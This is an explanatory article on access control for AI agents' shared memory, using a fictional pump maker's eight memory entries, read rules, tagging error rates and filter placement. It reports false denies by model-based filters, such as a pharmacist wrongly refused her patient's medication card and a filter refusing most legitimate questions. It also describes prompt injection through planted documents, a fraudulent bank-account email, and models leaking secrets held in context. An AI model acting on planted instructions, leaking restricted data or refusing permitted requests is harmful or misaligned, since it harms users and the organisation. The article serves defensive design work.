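# Access control by role in AI agents' memory retrieval, and its dependence on accurate metadata

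## What agent memory is and what access control adds to it

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks over several steps, for example by reading files, calling other software or sending messages. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It works from its context, the text the program gives it for that call, which is limited in size. Agents therefore keep long-term memory in a store outside the model. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) defines such memory as the ability to "persist, organize, and selectively recall information across interactions".

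A memory entry is one stored item, which can be a fact, a message, a passage from a document or a summary. An agent with a single user needs a memory that finds the right entry for each request. Companies, hospitals and schools let many people share one agent and one memory store, so an entry that answers a person's question may contain information that person isn't allowed to see. Access control is the set of rules and checks that decide, for each person and each entry, whether the agent may use the entry in its reply. The principal is the person or agent on whose behalf a request is made.

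### How an agent writes and finds memories

To write an entry, the agent passes the text through an embedding model, which turns it into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The store saves the vector with the text and metadata, such as the writer, the date and, in a shared store, access tags listing who may read the entry.

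Retrieval starts by turning the request into a vector too. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) gives the usual calculation. For a request *q* with vector $v_q$ and an entry $m_i$ with vector $v_i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(q, m_i) = w_i \cdot \frac{v_q^\top v_i}{\lVert v_q \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and is near 0 when the texts have little in common. The weight $w_i$, between 0 and 1, lets a system favour entries that it rates as important; conventional systems set every weight to 1. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) also distinguishes semantic retrieval, which uses similarity alone, from weighted retrieval. The program then puts the text of the *k* highest-scoring entries into the model's context along with the request, and the model receives nothing else from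 memory in that call.

This formula does not include the principal, so an intern and a chief executive who type the same sentence get the same *k* entries. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the basic failures of shared memory, as when a customer-support agent retrieves billing notes that only finance agents should see, because the notes resemble the question.

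### A company memory with eight entries

At Tarn Pumps, a fictional firm, the engineering, HR and finance departments share one agent and one memory. A software supplier hosts this memory in the same database as that of another customer, Osprey Foods. Each customer is a tenant, meaning that its data must stay separate from every other customer's. Sensitivity runs from 1 (internal) through 2 (confidential) to 3 (restricted).

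| Entry | Text | Tenant | Sensitivity | Roles that may read it | What it may justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | The controller release moves from 3 March to 17 March. | Tarn | 1 | engineering, HR, finance | action |
| M2 | The controller firmware still fails its pressure test above 9 bar. | Tarn | 2 | engineering | action |
| M3 | Dana Ruiz is on medical leave until 1 April. | Tarn | 3 | HR | report only |
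| M4 | Senior engineers earn between 78,000 and 96,000 euros. | Tarn | 2 | HR, finance | action |
| M5 | Pay invoice 2210 from Kessler Tools, 41,300 euros. | Tarn | 2 | finance | action |
| M6 | An email in the name of Kessler Tools gives a new bank account. | Tarn | 2 | finance | report only |
| M7 | Summary by the agent, from M1 and M3: the release slipped because Dana Ruiz is on medical leave. | Tarn | 3 | HR | report only |
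| M8 | The new filling-line controller goes live in May, not March. | Osprey | 1 | engineering, HR, finance | action |

Four people at Tarn use the agent. Ines is an engineer with clearance 2, so she may read entries up to sensitivity 2. Omar works in HR with clearance 3, Petra in finance with clearance 2, and Jonas is a temporary clerk in finance with clearance 1.

Ines asks why the controller release has moved. Suppose that M7 scores 0.91, M1 0.86, M8 0.79, M2 0.71 and everything else less, and that *k* is 3. The top three entries go into the model's context, including a colleague's medical leave and another company's schedule. These forbidden entries displace M2, the test failure, which Ines is allowed to read and would want to know about.

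Ines asked a normal question about her own project, and no attack was involved. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites a similar finding by Yang and colleagues that benign interactions alone can cause leakage between users.

### Why an instruction to the model is the weaker protection

A developer could leave the search unchanged and instruct the model not to tell engineers about medical leave. This is easy and has some effect, but it still puts the private information into the context and relies on the model to write as if it weren't there.

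Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested how well models withhold information they have been given. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A reader, normally the same model in a fresh call, then saw two stories and had to pick the one that went with a given secret, so guessing blindly would be right half the time. No story contained the word itself, but the reader still picked correctly in 79.3% of trials with Llama 4, 78.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 70.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Opus, the reader did equally well when the model had not been told to keep the word secret. Under a stricter order to avoid every associated theme, most models wrote stories so far removed from the secret that the reader tended to pick the wrong one, but an observer who expects this can reverse the guess.

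Leaking a one-word secret in a short story is quite different from leaking information in answer to a question about salaries. In these tests, no model leaked the secret in short jokes, and only Llama 4 leaked it in five-paragraph essays, which are probably closer than stories to many of a company agent's replies. However, leakage rose sharply with model size in both model families that Holtzman and West compared, so using a bigger model would not obviously solve the problem. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found more generally that an observer can infer a secret in the context from ordinary outputs, even when the model refuses to state it.

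*GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory shared by several principals, comes closer to Tarn's situation. It has 2,218 test questions and 91 long simulated histories from medical, office, education and household settings. One method it tests puts the whole history into the context, together with the requester's identity and the access policy, and leaves the decision to the model. With GPT-5.4, this method broke the access rules in 33.9% of the office tests and 10.4% of the medical ones. It also had the best combined score for usefulness, access control and forgetting in most settings, because a model that can see the full history answers legitimate questions well. The instruction therefore has some value, but leaks in a third of the office tests are still a lot for a company to accept.

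MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which K. J. Biba wrote for the US Air Force, uses the term "reference monitor" for the component that should make access decisions. The monitor must check every access, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and its designers must be able to prove that it enforces the policy. A language model instructed to enforce the policy doesn't meet the second and third requirements, because the text it reads can change what it does and no one has a proof that it will follow an instruction.

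Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, also want access decisions made outside the model that does the work, because that model is open to prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that the model will read. Instead of plain allow-or-deny rules, they propose a separate reasoning engine that weighs relationships, intentions and legal norms, and that can redact or summarize an entry rather than withhold it. This could help Ines, who could use a version of M7 without the medical detail. But such an engine can misjudge what an entry or request means, and theirs is a position paper without an experiment.

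Language models have had middling results as access filters. *ARBITER* (2025) uses a language model to check requests against roles and reaches 85% accuracy on synthetic data. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) notes that ARBITER's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.89 over 389 queries, below the 0.93 to 0.94 of a simple static filter.

A memory entry that never enters the context cannot affect the answer, whatever the model and however the user words the question. But the same content can still reach the model through another entry that repeats it, as M7 repeats M3.

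### Roles, attributes and the read rule

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to people, which gives a program a rule for withholding text. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it as the usual practice in retrieval systems. Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, describe a role as a container for permissions. An HR role, for example, holds the permissions for personnel work, and whoever joins HR gets all of them at once. A person can have several roles. In their design, each user also has exactly one security clearance, and each document has exactly one classification and a list of permitted roles. The vector database filters on these fields during the search.

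With tenants added, the rule for a principal *p* and an entry *m* reads

$$\mathrm{read}(p,m) = 1 \iff T(p) = T(m) \;\wedge\; L(m) \le C(p) \;\wedge\; R(p) \cap A(m) \neq \varnothing$$

Here *T* is the tenant, *L* the entry's sensitivity, *C* the principal's clearance, *R* the set of the principal's roles and *A* the set of roles on the entry's list. All three conditions must hold. The first requires the same tenant, the second requires a sensitivity no higher than the clearance, and the third requires at least one role in common.

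Each condition blocks a memory that the other two would allow. Ines has the engineering role and enough clearance for Osprey's schedule in M8, so only the tenant check keeps it from her. Jonas works in finance, but his clearance of 1 is too low for the invoice in M5. Petra has enough clearance for the test failure in M2, but her role, finance, is not on its list.

If the search ranks only the entries for which the rule gives 1, Ines's question returns M1 and M2, and the same question from Omar returns M7, M1 and M3. Systems apply the rule at different points in the search, which changes the results.

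Roles are too coarse for some decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an officer who may see claim 4471 because it is in her queue, but may not see claim 4472, although her role is the same in both cases. Attribute-based access control handles this by basing the decision on properties of the person, the entry and the situation. This adds a condition to the formula, such as that *m* belongs to a case assigned to *p*. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, build authorization for agents as a conjunction of this kind. Conditions on role, data class, memory scope, remaining budget and human approval must all be met before the agent acts. Each added condition needs its own piece of metadata, on the entry or on the person, and any of these pieces can be wrong.

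### Reading an entry and relying on it

Petra tells the agent to pay invoice 2210. The search returns M5, the invoice, and M6, the email with the new bank account. Petra is allowed to read both, so the read rule lets both through. If the email is fraudulent and the agent sends 41,300 euros to the new account, Tarn loses the money even though nobody saw anything they weren't allowed to read.

The rule settled who may read M6, and the last column of the table specifies what the agent may use it to justify. An authority tag of "report only" lets the agent tell Petra about the email but forbids it to change the payment because of it. Security writers call limits on who may read information confidentiality, and they treat limits on what it may justify as a matter of integrity. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes the general case, in which an attacker without any privileges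 plants instructions in a low-classification document that everyone may read, and the model carries them out. *Protection Is Not One Event* likewise observes that a count of zero unauthorized retrievals gives no information about what happens after an authorized one.

Both concerns are half a century old. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) set out a mathematical model that precisely defined "security" and "compromise" for military systems holding documents of several classifications. Biba restated that line of work as two axioms. A subject (an active process or user) may observe an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's, and may modify an object only if the subject's level is no higher than the object's. Together, the axioms let information move up but not down. The clearance condition in the read rule is the first axiom. The second matters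 as soon as an agent writes, because an agent that has read M3 at level 3 must not put a summary of it into an entry at level 1.

Biba wrote that protection is "two-pronged", covering both the proper dissemination of information and its validity, and that work so far had addressed only dissemination. His strict integrity policy reverses the earlier model's rules and replaces levels of secrecy with levels of trustworthiness. He also distinguished direct threats, which he compared to an assault with a knife, from indirect ones, which he compared to poison in someone's food. M6 is an indirect threat, because Petra's own agent fetches it and acts on it.

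Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) supplied the mathematics for combining ranks with categories. A security class can pair a level, such as "secret", with a set of categories, such as medical and financial. Combined medical and financial information may flow only to a place that carries both categories. With Tarn's role lists, by contrast, any one listed role is enough, and this difference matters when an agent merges two entries with different lists. Denning also saw that most access controls of the time governed immediate access to an object but not where the information went afterwards. For example, a filter that guards only M3 does not protect the summary in M7. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) is the standard tutorial that brings together Denning's axioms and the Bell–LaPadula model.

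### False permits and false denies

A memory filter can make two kinds of error. A false permit is an entry that the filter releases to a principal who should not have it, such as M7 or M8 in Ines's context. A false deny is an entry that the permission check withholds even though the principal is allowed to read it and it was relevant enough to be retrieved. An entry left out because other permitted entries outrank it is not a false deny.

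The four people and eight entries at Tarn make 32 pairs. Under the read rule, Ines may read two entries, Omar four, Petra four and Jonas one, so the filter should permit 11 pairs and refuse 21. The false permit rate is the share of those 21 that it permits, and the false deny rate is the share of the 11 that it refuses. Both rates are needed to evaluate a filter. Margalit and colleagues call a retrieval "scope-sound" when every entry it returns is one that the requesting agent may view. This works well as a definition of having no false permits, but a filter that returns nothing to anybody also satisfies it. Such a filter would have a false permit rate of 0 out of 21 and a false deny rate of 11 out of 11.

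*GateMem* shows the two errors trading against each other. It compares ordinary retrieval with retrieval that also uses metadata on the requester and the access policy. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the results in per cent were:

| Setting | Useful answers, ordinary retrieval | Useful answers, with policy metadata | Access violations, ordinary retrieval | Access violations, with policy metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
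| Medical | 64.8 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 10.9 |
| Office | 74.0 | 76.0 | 29.8 | 19.9 |
| Education | 32.8 | 22.2 | 12.8 | 9.4 |
| Household | 51.1 | 39.1 | 19.0 | 14.7 |

Violations fell in all four settings, and useful answers fell in every setting except the office, so reducing violations need not make answers less useful. In one medical case with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, a pharmacist asked for a patient's current medication card, which she was entitled to see, and the policy-aware system told her she had no access. *GateMem* scores the final answer, so the percentages don't measure filter errors alone. A model that refuses out of caution or leaves out one drug lowers the usefulness score just as a blocked entry does.

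Both errors depend on what the company would want if it knew all the facts, but the filter has only the tags. Suppose someone files the note about Dana Ruiz's leave as a general staffing notice, with sensitivity 1 and all three roles on its list. The read rule then gives 1 for Ines, and the filter applies the rule correctly, which results in a false permit. If someone mistakenly tags M1 with only the finance role, the filter still applies the rule correctly but denies Ines the date of her own release. A test that compares the filter's decisions with the tags will find no error in either case.

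*AIM* (2026), a framework for memory shared by several users and agents, divides access control between a fixed rule and a language model. The rule, applied at the retrieval index, allows only the owner to retrieve memories classified as private. The language model does the classifying, so users don't have to tag their own messages. If the model labels a private message as shared, the rule does not stop others from retrieving it.

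## How memories get their tags and how often the tags are right

The read rule at Tarn Pumps compares a person's tenant, roles and clearance with the tags on an entry. The store usually gets those tags from one or more of five sources when the agent writes the entry.

| Where the tag comes from | What this needs | Who can change the tag | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions in the source system | A mapping from that system's groups to the memory's roles | Anyone who can share the folder or document | The folder is open to too many people |
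| The channel the entry arrived through | A separate, authenticated connection for each tenant, mailbox or tool | Whoever configures the connections | One tag covers very mixed content |
| Keyword rules | A word list, and a default for text that matches nothing | Whoever keeps the list, and any writer who picks other words | Sensitive text without a listed word gets the default |
| A model's classification | A description of the classes, or examples to train on | Whoever writes the description, and any writer whose text sways the model | A plausible list of roles that isn't the company's |
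| A person's choice | Time, and knowledge of the policy | The person who files the entry | Two people tag the same text differently |

### Tags from the source system or the channel

Copying works well for a company whose document system already controls access, because nobody has to judge the text a second time. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, used it for a synthetic company archive. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents found by a search.) The program split 1,000 documents into 300-token passages (a token is a word or part of one), and each passage inherited its document's tenant and sensitivity. But a passage can be far less sensitive than its document. If Tarn's HR department files a staffing report with one paragraph on Dana Ruiz's medical leave and ten on vacancies, every passage gets sensitivity 3 and the HR role, and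 Ines can't find the vacancy in her own team.

Some systems reuse tags made for a different purpose. Chen and Taipalus (2026), in *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, loaded 16,412 medical question-answer pairs that the source files had already labelled by question type, such as "symptoms" or "treatment". Their system uses that type as the access tag, and a small database lists the types each role may read. But a type describes a topic, and "treatment" covers both intensive-care dosages and ordinary advice. A patient who asks about treatments for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, therefore gets no answer.

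Even this four-role prototype has discrepancies. The written policy gives doctors but not patients access to symptoms, yet a sample run releases them to a patient. GPT-3.5, which sorts incoming questions into types, put the same question about clinical trials under "research" for a patient and "outlook" for a researcher. The researcher may read both types, so the error did no harm in that case.

A tag can also come from the route by which an entry arrived. Thornton divided 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron among five tenants according to the company's departments. The route is about the best source for tenant tags, since the connection that brings in Osprey's data belongs to Osprey whatever the data contains. The route also suits authority tags, since a program can mark M6 "report only" because it came from an outside mail server, without analyzing its text.

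The route is a much weaker guide to sensitivity, because Petra's mailbox holds both bank details and lunch invitations. In a third collection, the annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, Thornton set the sensitivity by section number. Thornton labelled Items 1 to 4 PUBLIC and Items 5 and 13 RESTRICTED, although anyone can read the whole filing. These labels are adequate for an experiment on leakage, which only needs a boundary that information could cross, but they are not judgements of how sensitive the text is.

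Thornton wants the system to assign the tenant and sensitivity labels, because an uploader who can choose them can forge them. In his simulated attacks, the planted passages are labeled PUBLIC. He also suggests signing the metadata cryptographically when an entry comes in. A signature would expose later changes to a tag, but not a tag that was already wrong when it was signed.

### Keyword rules and the 92 per cent

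Thornton used keywords to label the Enron emails by sensitivity. Signs of attorney-client privilege, shared passwords or strategy memos made an email RESTRICTED, while deal negotiations, valuations and board communications made it CONFIDENTIAL. INTERNAL was for ordinary departmental mail and PUBLIC for company-wide announcements. The rules marked 92% of the emails PUBLIC, 6.7% CONFIDENTIAL, 0.7% RESTRICTED and 0.3% INTERNAL.

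About 46,000 emails are tagged PUBLIC, the class for announcements, and only about 150 are tagged INTERNAL. Thornton considers this realistic because most email is routine, but he defines routine mail between colleagues as INTERNAL. More likely, PUBLIC was the default for any email without a keyword. If so, most PUBLIC tags mean only that the email contained none of the listed words.

A program that marked every email PUBLIC would match 92% of these labels, but it would make all of the roughly 350 RESTRICTED emails available to everyone in the tenant.

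Keyword matching misses more in some kinds of text than in others. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) uses 1,000 documents to compare 48 text patterns with a model trained for the task. The patterns match strings with a fixed format, such as card numbers and access key prefixes.

| Category | Patterns, % correct | Trained model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
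| Credentials | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| Safe | 87.2 | 98.0 |
| Personal data | 52.0 | 100.0 |
| Financial | 48.0 | 100.0 |
| Malicious | 38.0 | 95.3 |
| Confidential | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Medical | 0.0 | 68.0 |
| All documents | 52.7 | 95.0 |

The patterns did well on credentials, which have a recognizable form, but found none of the confidential or medical documents. A simple rule would also miss Tarn's M4, since "Senior engineers earn between 78,000 and 96,000 euros" doesn't contain the word "salary".

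The model scored 95.0% overall but misclassified nearly a third of the medical documents. Each error would not necessarily cause a leak, because a medical document classified as personal data may still get a strict access tag. The benchmark and the model come from the same project, so the model could do worse on an outside test.

### Error rates for each class

Overall accuracy is an average weighted by how common each class is. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of entries whose right class is *c*, and $r_c$ the share of those that actually get the tag *c*. Then

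$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_c \pi_c \, r_c$$

If the Enron labels are right, the program that marks everything PUBLIC has $r = 1$ for PUBLIC and $r = 0$ for the other three classes, so its accuracy is 0.92. RESTRICTED has a weight of 0.007 in this sum, so a tagger that misses every RESTRICTED email loses less than one percentage point of accuracy.

For access control, the direction of an error matters as well. Each class therefore needs two rates:

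$$U_c = P(\text{tag lower than } c \mid \text{right class } c), \qquad O_c = P(\text{tag higher than } c \mid \text{right class } c)$$

Tagging an entry too low can cause a false permit, and tagging it too high can cause a false deny. The all-PUBLIC program tags every INTERNAL, CONFIDENTIAL and RESTRICTED entry too low, so its $U$ is 100% for all three levels, which is clearly a bad result.

Rare classes also need a check of what share of the entries with a given tag should have it. Suppose a better tagger finds 90% of the 350 RESTRICTED emails and wrongly gives that tag to 1% of the other 49,650. It then applies 315 RESTRICTED tags correctly and about 497 wrongly, so roughly six in ten are mistakes. Its accuracy at deciding whether an email is RESTRICTED is 98.9%, lower than the 99.3% of a program that never uses the tag.

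Role lists have no order, so the errors have to be counted role by role. With *N* roles in total, the right list $A(m)$ and the list actually written $A'(m)$, the two rates are

$$\text{added} = \frac{\sum_m |A'(m) \setminus A(m)|}{\sum_m (N - |A(m)|)}, \qquad \text{missing} = \frac{\sum_m |A(m) \setminus A'(m)|}{\sum_m |A(m)|}$$

Tarn's eight entries and three roles make 24 entry-role pairs. Of these, 13 belong on the lists and 11 don't. If someone opens M3, the note about Dana's leave, to all three roles, seven of the eight lists are still right. The rate of added roles is 2 out of 11, or 18%, and the rate of missing roles is zero.

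Each rate should appear with the number of cases it is based on. A random sample of a thousand Enron emails would contain only about seven RESTRICTED ones, so tagging all seven correctly would be weak evidence that a tagger reliably identifies them.

### Models as taggers

*Privacy Conductor* (Ryan Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of models as taggers. Ryan Thornton is not the Scott Thornton of the Enron experiment. The researchers wrote labels by hand for 105 documents of an imaginary clinic, then had a model generate texts to fit them. Each label includes a sensitivity tier, such as "internal" or "clinical standard", and a list of roles that may receive the document. A fixed program uses the labels to decide whether each of 24 people gets each document, for a total of 2,520 decisions. For the more sensitive tiers, it also checks a register of who is responsible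 for which patient.

With the handwritten labels, the program reproduced the intended policy in all 2,520 cases. The researchers then had models write the labels, using seven configurations of six models from two providers. The models chose the right tier for 78% to 86% of the documents. They reproduced the list of permitted roles much less often, and the worst configuration did so for only 23% of the documents.

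Thornton and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between describing a document and deciding who should have it. A text about someone's medication is good evidence that it is clinical, but the clinic decides whether billing staff may read it, and the text doesn't record that decision. Similarly, any reader can tell that Tarn's M4 concerns pay, but nothing in it indicates that finance may see it and engineering may not.

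Counting exact matches is strict, since a list with one extra role scores the same as a list that is entirely wrong. The handwritten lists also reflect the researchers' own policy, and a model may have followed a different one that another clinic would accept. A second measurement avoids this objection by comparing each configuration's own labels for the same documents across five identical requests. Between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. The upper figure is about 5% of all decisions, while the correct policy grants access in only 259 of them. Larger models, more reasoning and majority votes did not solve the problem.

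With so few permits, a program that refuses everything would be right in 89.7% of the 2,520 cases. In the group's second test, most of the correct answers are permits. It uses 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the US law on health information, of which 194 were lawful and 20 were prohibited. The most accurate configuration got 87.8% right, while permitting everything would have scored 90.7%. It permitted 11 of the prohibited disclosures, a false permit rate of 55%. These figures imply that it also refused about 15 of the lawful ones, a false deny rate of about 8%.

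Models can also learn to spot a label that is already in the text. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used US diplomatic cables, many of which still had traces of their official classification in the body. After the researchers removed three kinds of markers, the best model, BERT, reached 89.14% accuracy. Reading the stamp is a good method for a company that stamps its documents. An agent's own notes seldom have one, so only tests on cleaned text indicate how well a classifier would handle them.

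### Two filters that judge questions

The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* also gives accuracy figures for two filters, ARBITER and a confidentiality filter for a car maker's engineers. Both classify people's requests rather than stored entries, so the figures show how well models recognize forbidden or sensitive content, not how accurately memories are tagged.

*ARBITER* checks the answer against the roles as well as the question. Its test material comes from the game Dungeons & Dragons, with 603 spells as documents and character classes such as wizard and cleric as roles. Of the 389 test questions, the filter should block 261 and allow 128. The paper treats blocking as the positive result. Its recall *r* is therefore the share of forbidden questions that the filter blocks, and its precision *p* the share of blocked questions that were really forbidden. The error rates follow from these:

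$$\text{false permit rate} = 1 - r, \qquad \text{false deny rate} = \frac{261}{128} \, r \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

| Filter | Accuracy | F1 | False permits (derived) | False denies (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER with Qwen2.5-14B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 9% | 28% |
| ARBITER with Llama3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 7% | 63% |
| Static filter with Qwen2.5-14B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 2% | 25% |
| Refusing every question | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0% | 100% |

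Two thirds of the questions are forbidden, so a filter that refuses every question already gets an F1 of 0.80. The gap between an F1 of 0.89 and the static filter's 0.93 is therefore larger than it looks. With Llama3.1-8B, ARBITER refused more than 60% of the legitimate questions and still had an F1 of 0.83.

The static filter compares the user's role with each spell's tags, which are the character classes listed for it on a public website. Some of the filter's errors occurred because a similarity threshold kept relevant spells out of the search results, and others because the model answered from its own knowledge of the game. The tags had little to do with these errors. Language models' training data includes a lot of text about which characters can cast Fireball but nothing about who at Tarn may see the salary bands, so a real company could be harder for ARBITER than this test was.

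Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the second filter for the Korean car industry and described it in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*. It checks whether an engineer's question is safe enough to send to an outside language model. They trained a small model on 2,340 questions and tested it on 294, of which 103 were safe, 101 were sensitive and named a project, and 90 were sensitive without naming one. For example, a question about why a door bracket has to move reveals a weakness in the design even if it doesn't name the project.

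The filter caught 99.01% of the sensitive questions that named a project (100 of 101). *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that recall falls to 74.35% when the names are missing, but in the original paper that figure is the recall over questions with and without names together (142 of 191). Subtracting the questions with names leaves 42 of 90, so the filter caught fewer than half of the sensitive questions that didn't name a project. Like those questions, Tarn's M2, on the failed pressure test, is sensitive but contains no customer, person or project name to search for.

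### People as taggers

Byun and colleagues gave the same 294 questions to a human expert, who did about as well as the model. The expert identified 146 of the 191 sensitive questions, a recall of 76.44%, but also flagged 11 safe ones, compared with 3 for the model. Korean automotive engineers had written the questions with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the answers they intended were treated as correct. The expert disagreed with those answers on almost a fifth of the questions, so some of them may be debatable.

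Studies of labelling usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people agree on a share $p_o$ of the items and would agree on a share $p_e$ by assigning their labels at random in the same proportions, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The program that marks all Enron mail PUBLIC has $p_o = p_e = 0.92$, so its kappa is 0.

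People and models seem to agree well on concrete questions but less well on how sensitive information is. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had a model label 600 office tasks with the permissions each needs, such as reading a database or sending external email. A human reviewer checked 60 of the tasks and agreed with the model's labels with a kappa of 0.917 across 688 permission decisions. Resolving the disagreements raised the kappa to 0.967.

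*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) compares a model's labels for 80 software tools with human labels. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.95 across all attributes but only 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, while the humans rated it moderate because it could lead to phishing. In the project, a model proposes the labels and people review them. This saves work, but a reviewer who sees the model's label first may be inclined to accept it.

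Agreement among several models can overstate how reliable a tag is, because models with similar training data can make the same mistake. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), which classifies passages of privacy policies, reports a kappa of 0.858 among three models. On 3,726 passages that law students had labelled, the kappa between its method and the students' majority was 0.629. The method was right on 81.3% of the passages where all three students had agreed and on 57.7% of those where they had disagreed.

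Kappa can also be misleading for rare classes. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found a negative value for one category and attributed it to very few positive cases rather than real disagreement. Suppose two people at Tarn each mark 7 of 1,000 emails RESTRICTED, with 3 emails marked by both. They agree on 99.2% of the emails, but kappa is 0.42. A fourth email in common would raise kappa to 0.57. A count of the emails that both, one or neither marked is easier to interpret.

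### An accurate tag for the wrong policy

All of these accuracy figures compare a tag with some reference, which can itself be wrong. Suppose Tarn's HR department keeps its absence list, including the note on Dana's leave, in a planning folder that the whole company can open. The import copies the folder's access settings, so M3 gets sensitivity 1 and all three roles. A check against the document system finds that the tag matches, but Ines can read about a colleague's medical leave. If someone in HR corrected the tag by hand in the memory, running the import again would restore the wrong one.

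To find this error, the person responsible for the data has to decide, without looking at the folder, who should be able to read the note. Comparing the tag with that judgement tests the policy, while comparing it with the folder tests only the import.

Thornton and colleagues state that their perfect result over 2,520 decisions shows only that their system enforces the policy it is given. They treat the quality of that policy as a separate question. A law doesn't settle that question either. HIPAA limits who may see a clinical record, but it doesn't name the nurse who should see a particular patient's chart, so the clinic has to decide that and is responsible for the decision.

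A mismatch between tags and policy can also come from a flaw in the policy. Noyan compared the permissions his 600 tasks needed with what each department was allowed, and found 46 cases in which a realistic task required something the department didn't have. Revising the policy and the tasks together reduced the number to 3. The comparison exposed real gaps that would have caused false denies. But giving every department more access would also remove such conflicts, so a lower count doesn't show whether the policy was repaired or became too permissive.

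## Where in the search the permission check runs

Even a correct tag protects an entry only if a program applies it. Suppose every tag at Tarn Pumps is correct and Ines, the engineer, asks again why the controller release has moved. Without a permission check, the search ranks M7 (the summary that mentions a colleague's medical leave) first, followed by M1 (the new release date), M8 (Osprey's schedule) and M2 (the failed pressure test). Ines may read only M1 and M2, and the agent passes at most three entries to the model.

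A developer can place the check in four ways, which depend on different software and can give Ines different results.

| Design | What Ines's search returns | What has to work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-filtering | M1 | The filter, and every program that handles results before it | Lost entries, or a larger search |
| Pre-filtering | M1 and M2 | The program that adds the filter to each search, and the store that applies it | Slower or less accurate searches in large stores |
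| A separate index per tenant or role | M1 and M2 | The program that picks the index | Extra copies of shared entries |
| Row-level security in the database | M1 and M2, if the search is exact | The database's policy, and the identity it receives | Depends on whether the database checks before or after the search |

### Checking after the search

In post-filtering, the program searches the whole store, takes the three best matches and removes those that Ines may not read. M7 and M8 are removed, so only M1 reaches the model. M2 ranked fourth, so it never reached the filter. All three of the filter's decisions are correct, so testing them would not reveal that Ines doesn't learn about the failed pressure test.

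Checking permissions after retrieval is easy to add to an existing system. OpenFGA's *rag authorization*, a documentation page for an open-source permission system, tells developers to run the check before the retrieved documents reach the language model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks this pattern as the easiest to build but the weakest, because the store has already returned the forbidden text when the filter runs.

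Until the filter runs, other software can read M7. Many systems pass search results to a reranker, a second model that reorders them by comparing each text with the request. If the reranker runs before the filter, it receives the medical detail, perhaps on another company's servers. A debugging log may store all the candidates where any developer can open them. A cache that saves finished results under the question's wording alone could give Omar's results to Ines when she types the same words. Even from the message "3 results found, 1 shown", she can infer that two hidden entries match her question. Developers can prevent these leaks by filtering before the reranker, logging only entry numbers, keeping separate caches for people with different permissions and counting only what the user may read.

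The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* cites Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026) for the finding that retrieve-then-filter systems expose unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries. The survey doesn't specify what the context is exposed to. The user and the language model are unlikely, because a working filter removes forbidden entries before they reach either one. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) tested a post-filter and two other restricted designs and found no forbidden item in any of the 180,000 contexts they assembled. According to Liu, Namboothiri argues that the check must come before any learned component, which suggests that the context is exposed to the search and ranking software.

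If the 86.1% counts searches whose unfiltered results include at least one forbidden entry, it isn't surprising. When a user may read a share *s* of the store and permission is unrelated to similarity, the top *k* results include a forbidden entry with probability $1 - s^k$. For a user who may read two thirds of the store, that is 87% with five results. The figure would then be a reason to care about rerankers and logs, but it would not measure how often answers leak forbidden information.

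### How many results survive the filter

The same assumption gives the cost of post-filtering. Each of the top *k* results is readable with probability *s*, so

$$\text{average number left} = ks, \qquad P(\text{none left}) = (1-s)^k$$

If the permission check runs after a search for ten entries, a role allowed to read 5% of the store gets half an entry on average, and about 60% of its searches return nothing ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

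| Share the role may read | Average left of the top 10 | Nothing left of the top 10 | Nothing left of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 2 | 10.7% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90.4% | 60.5% |

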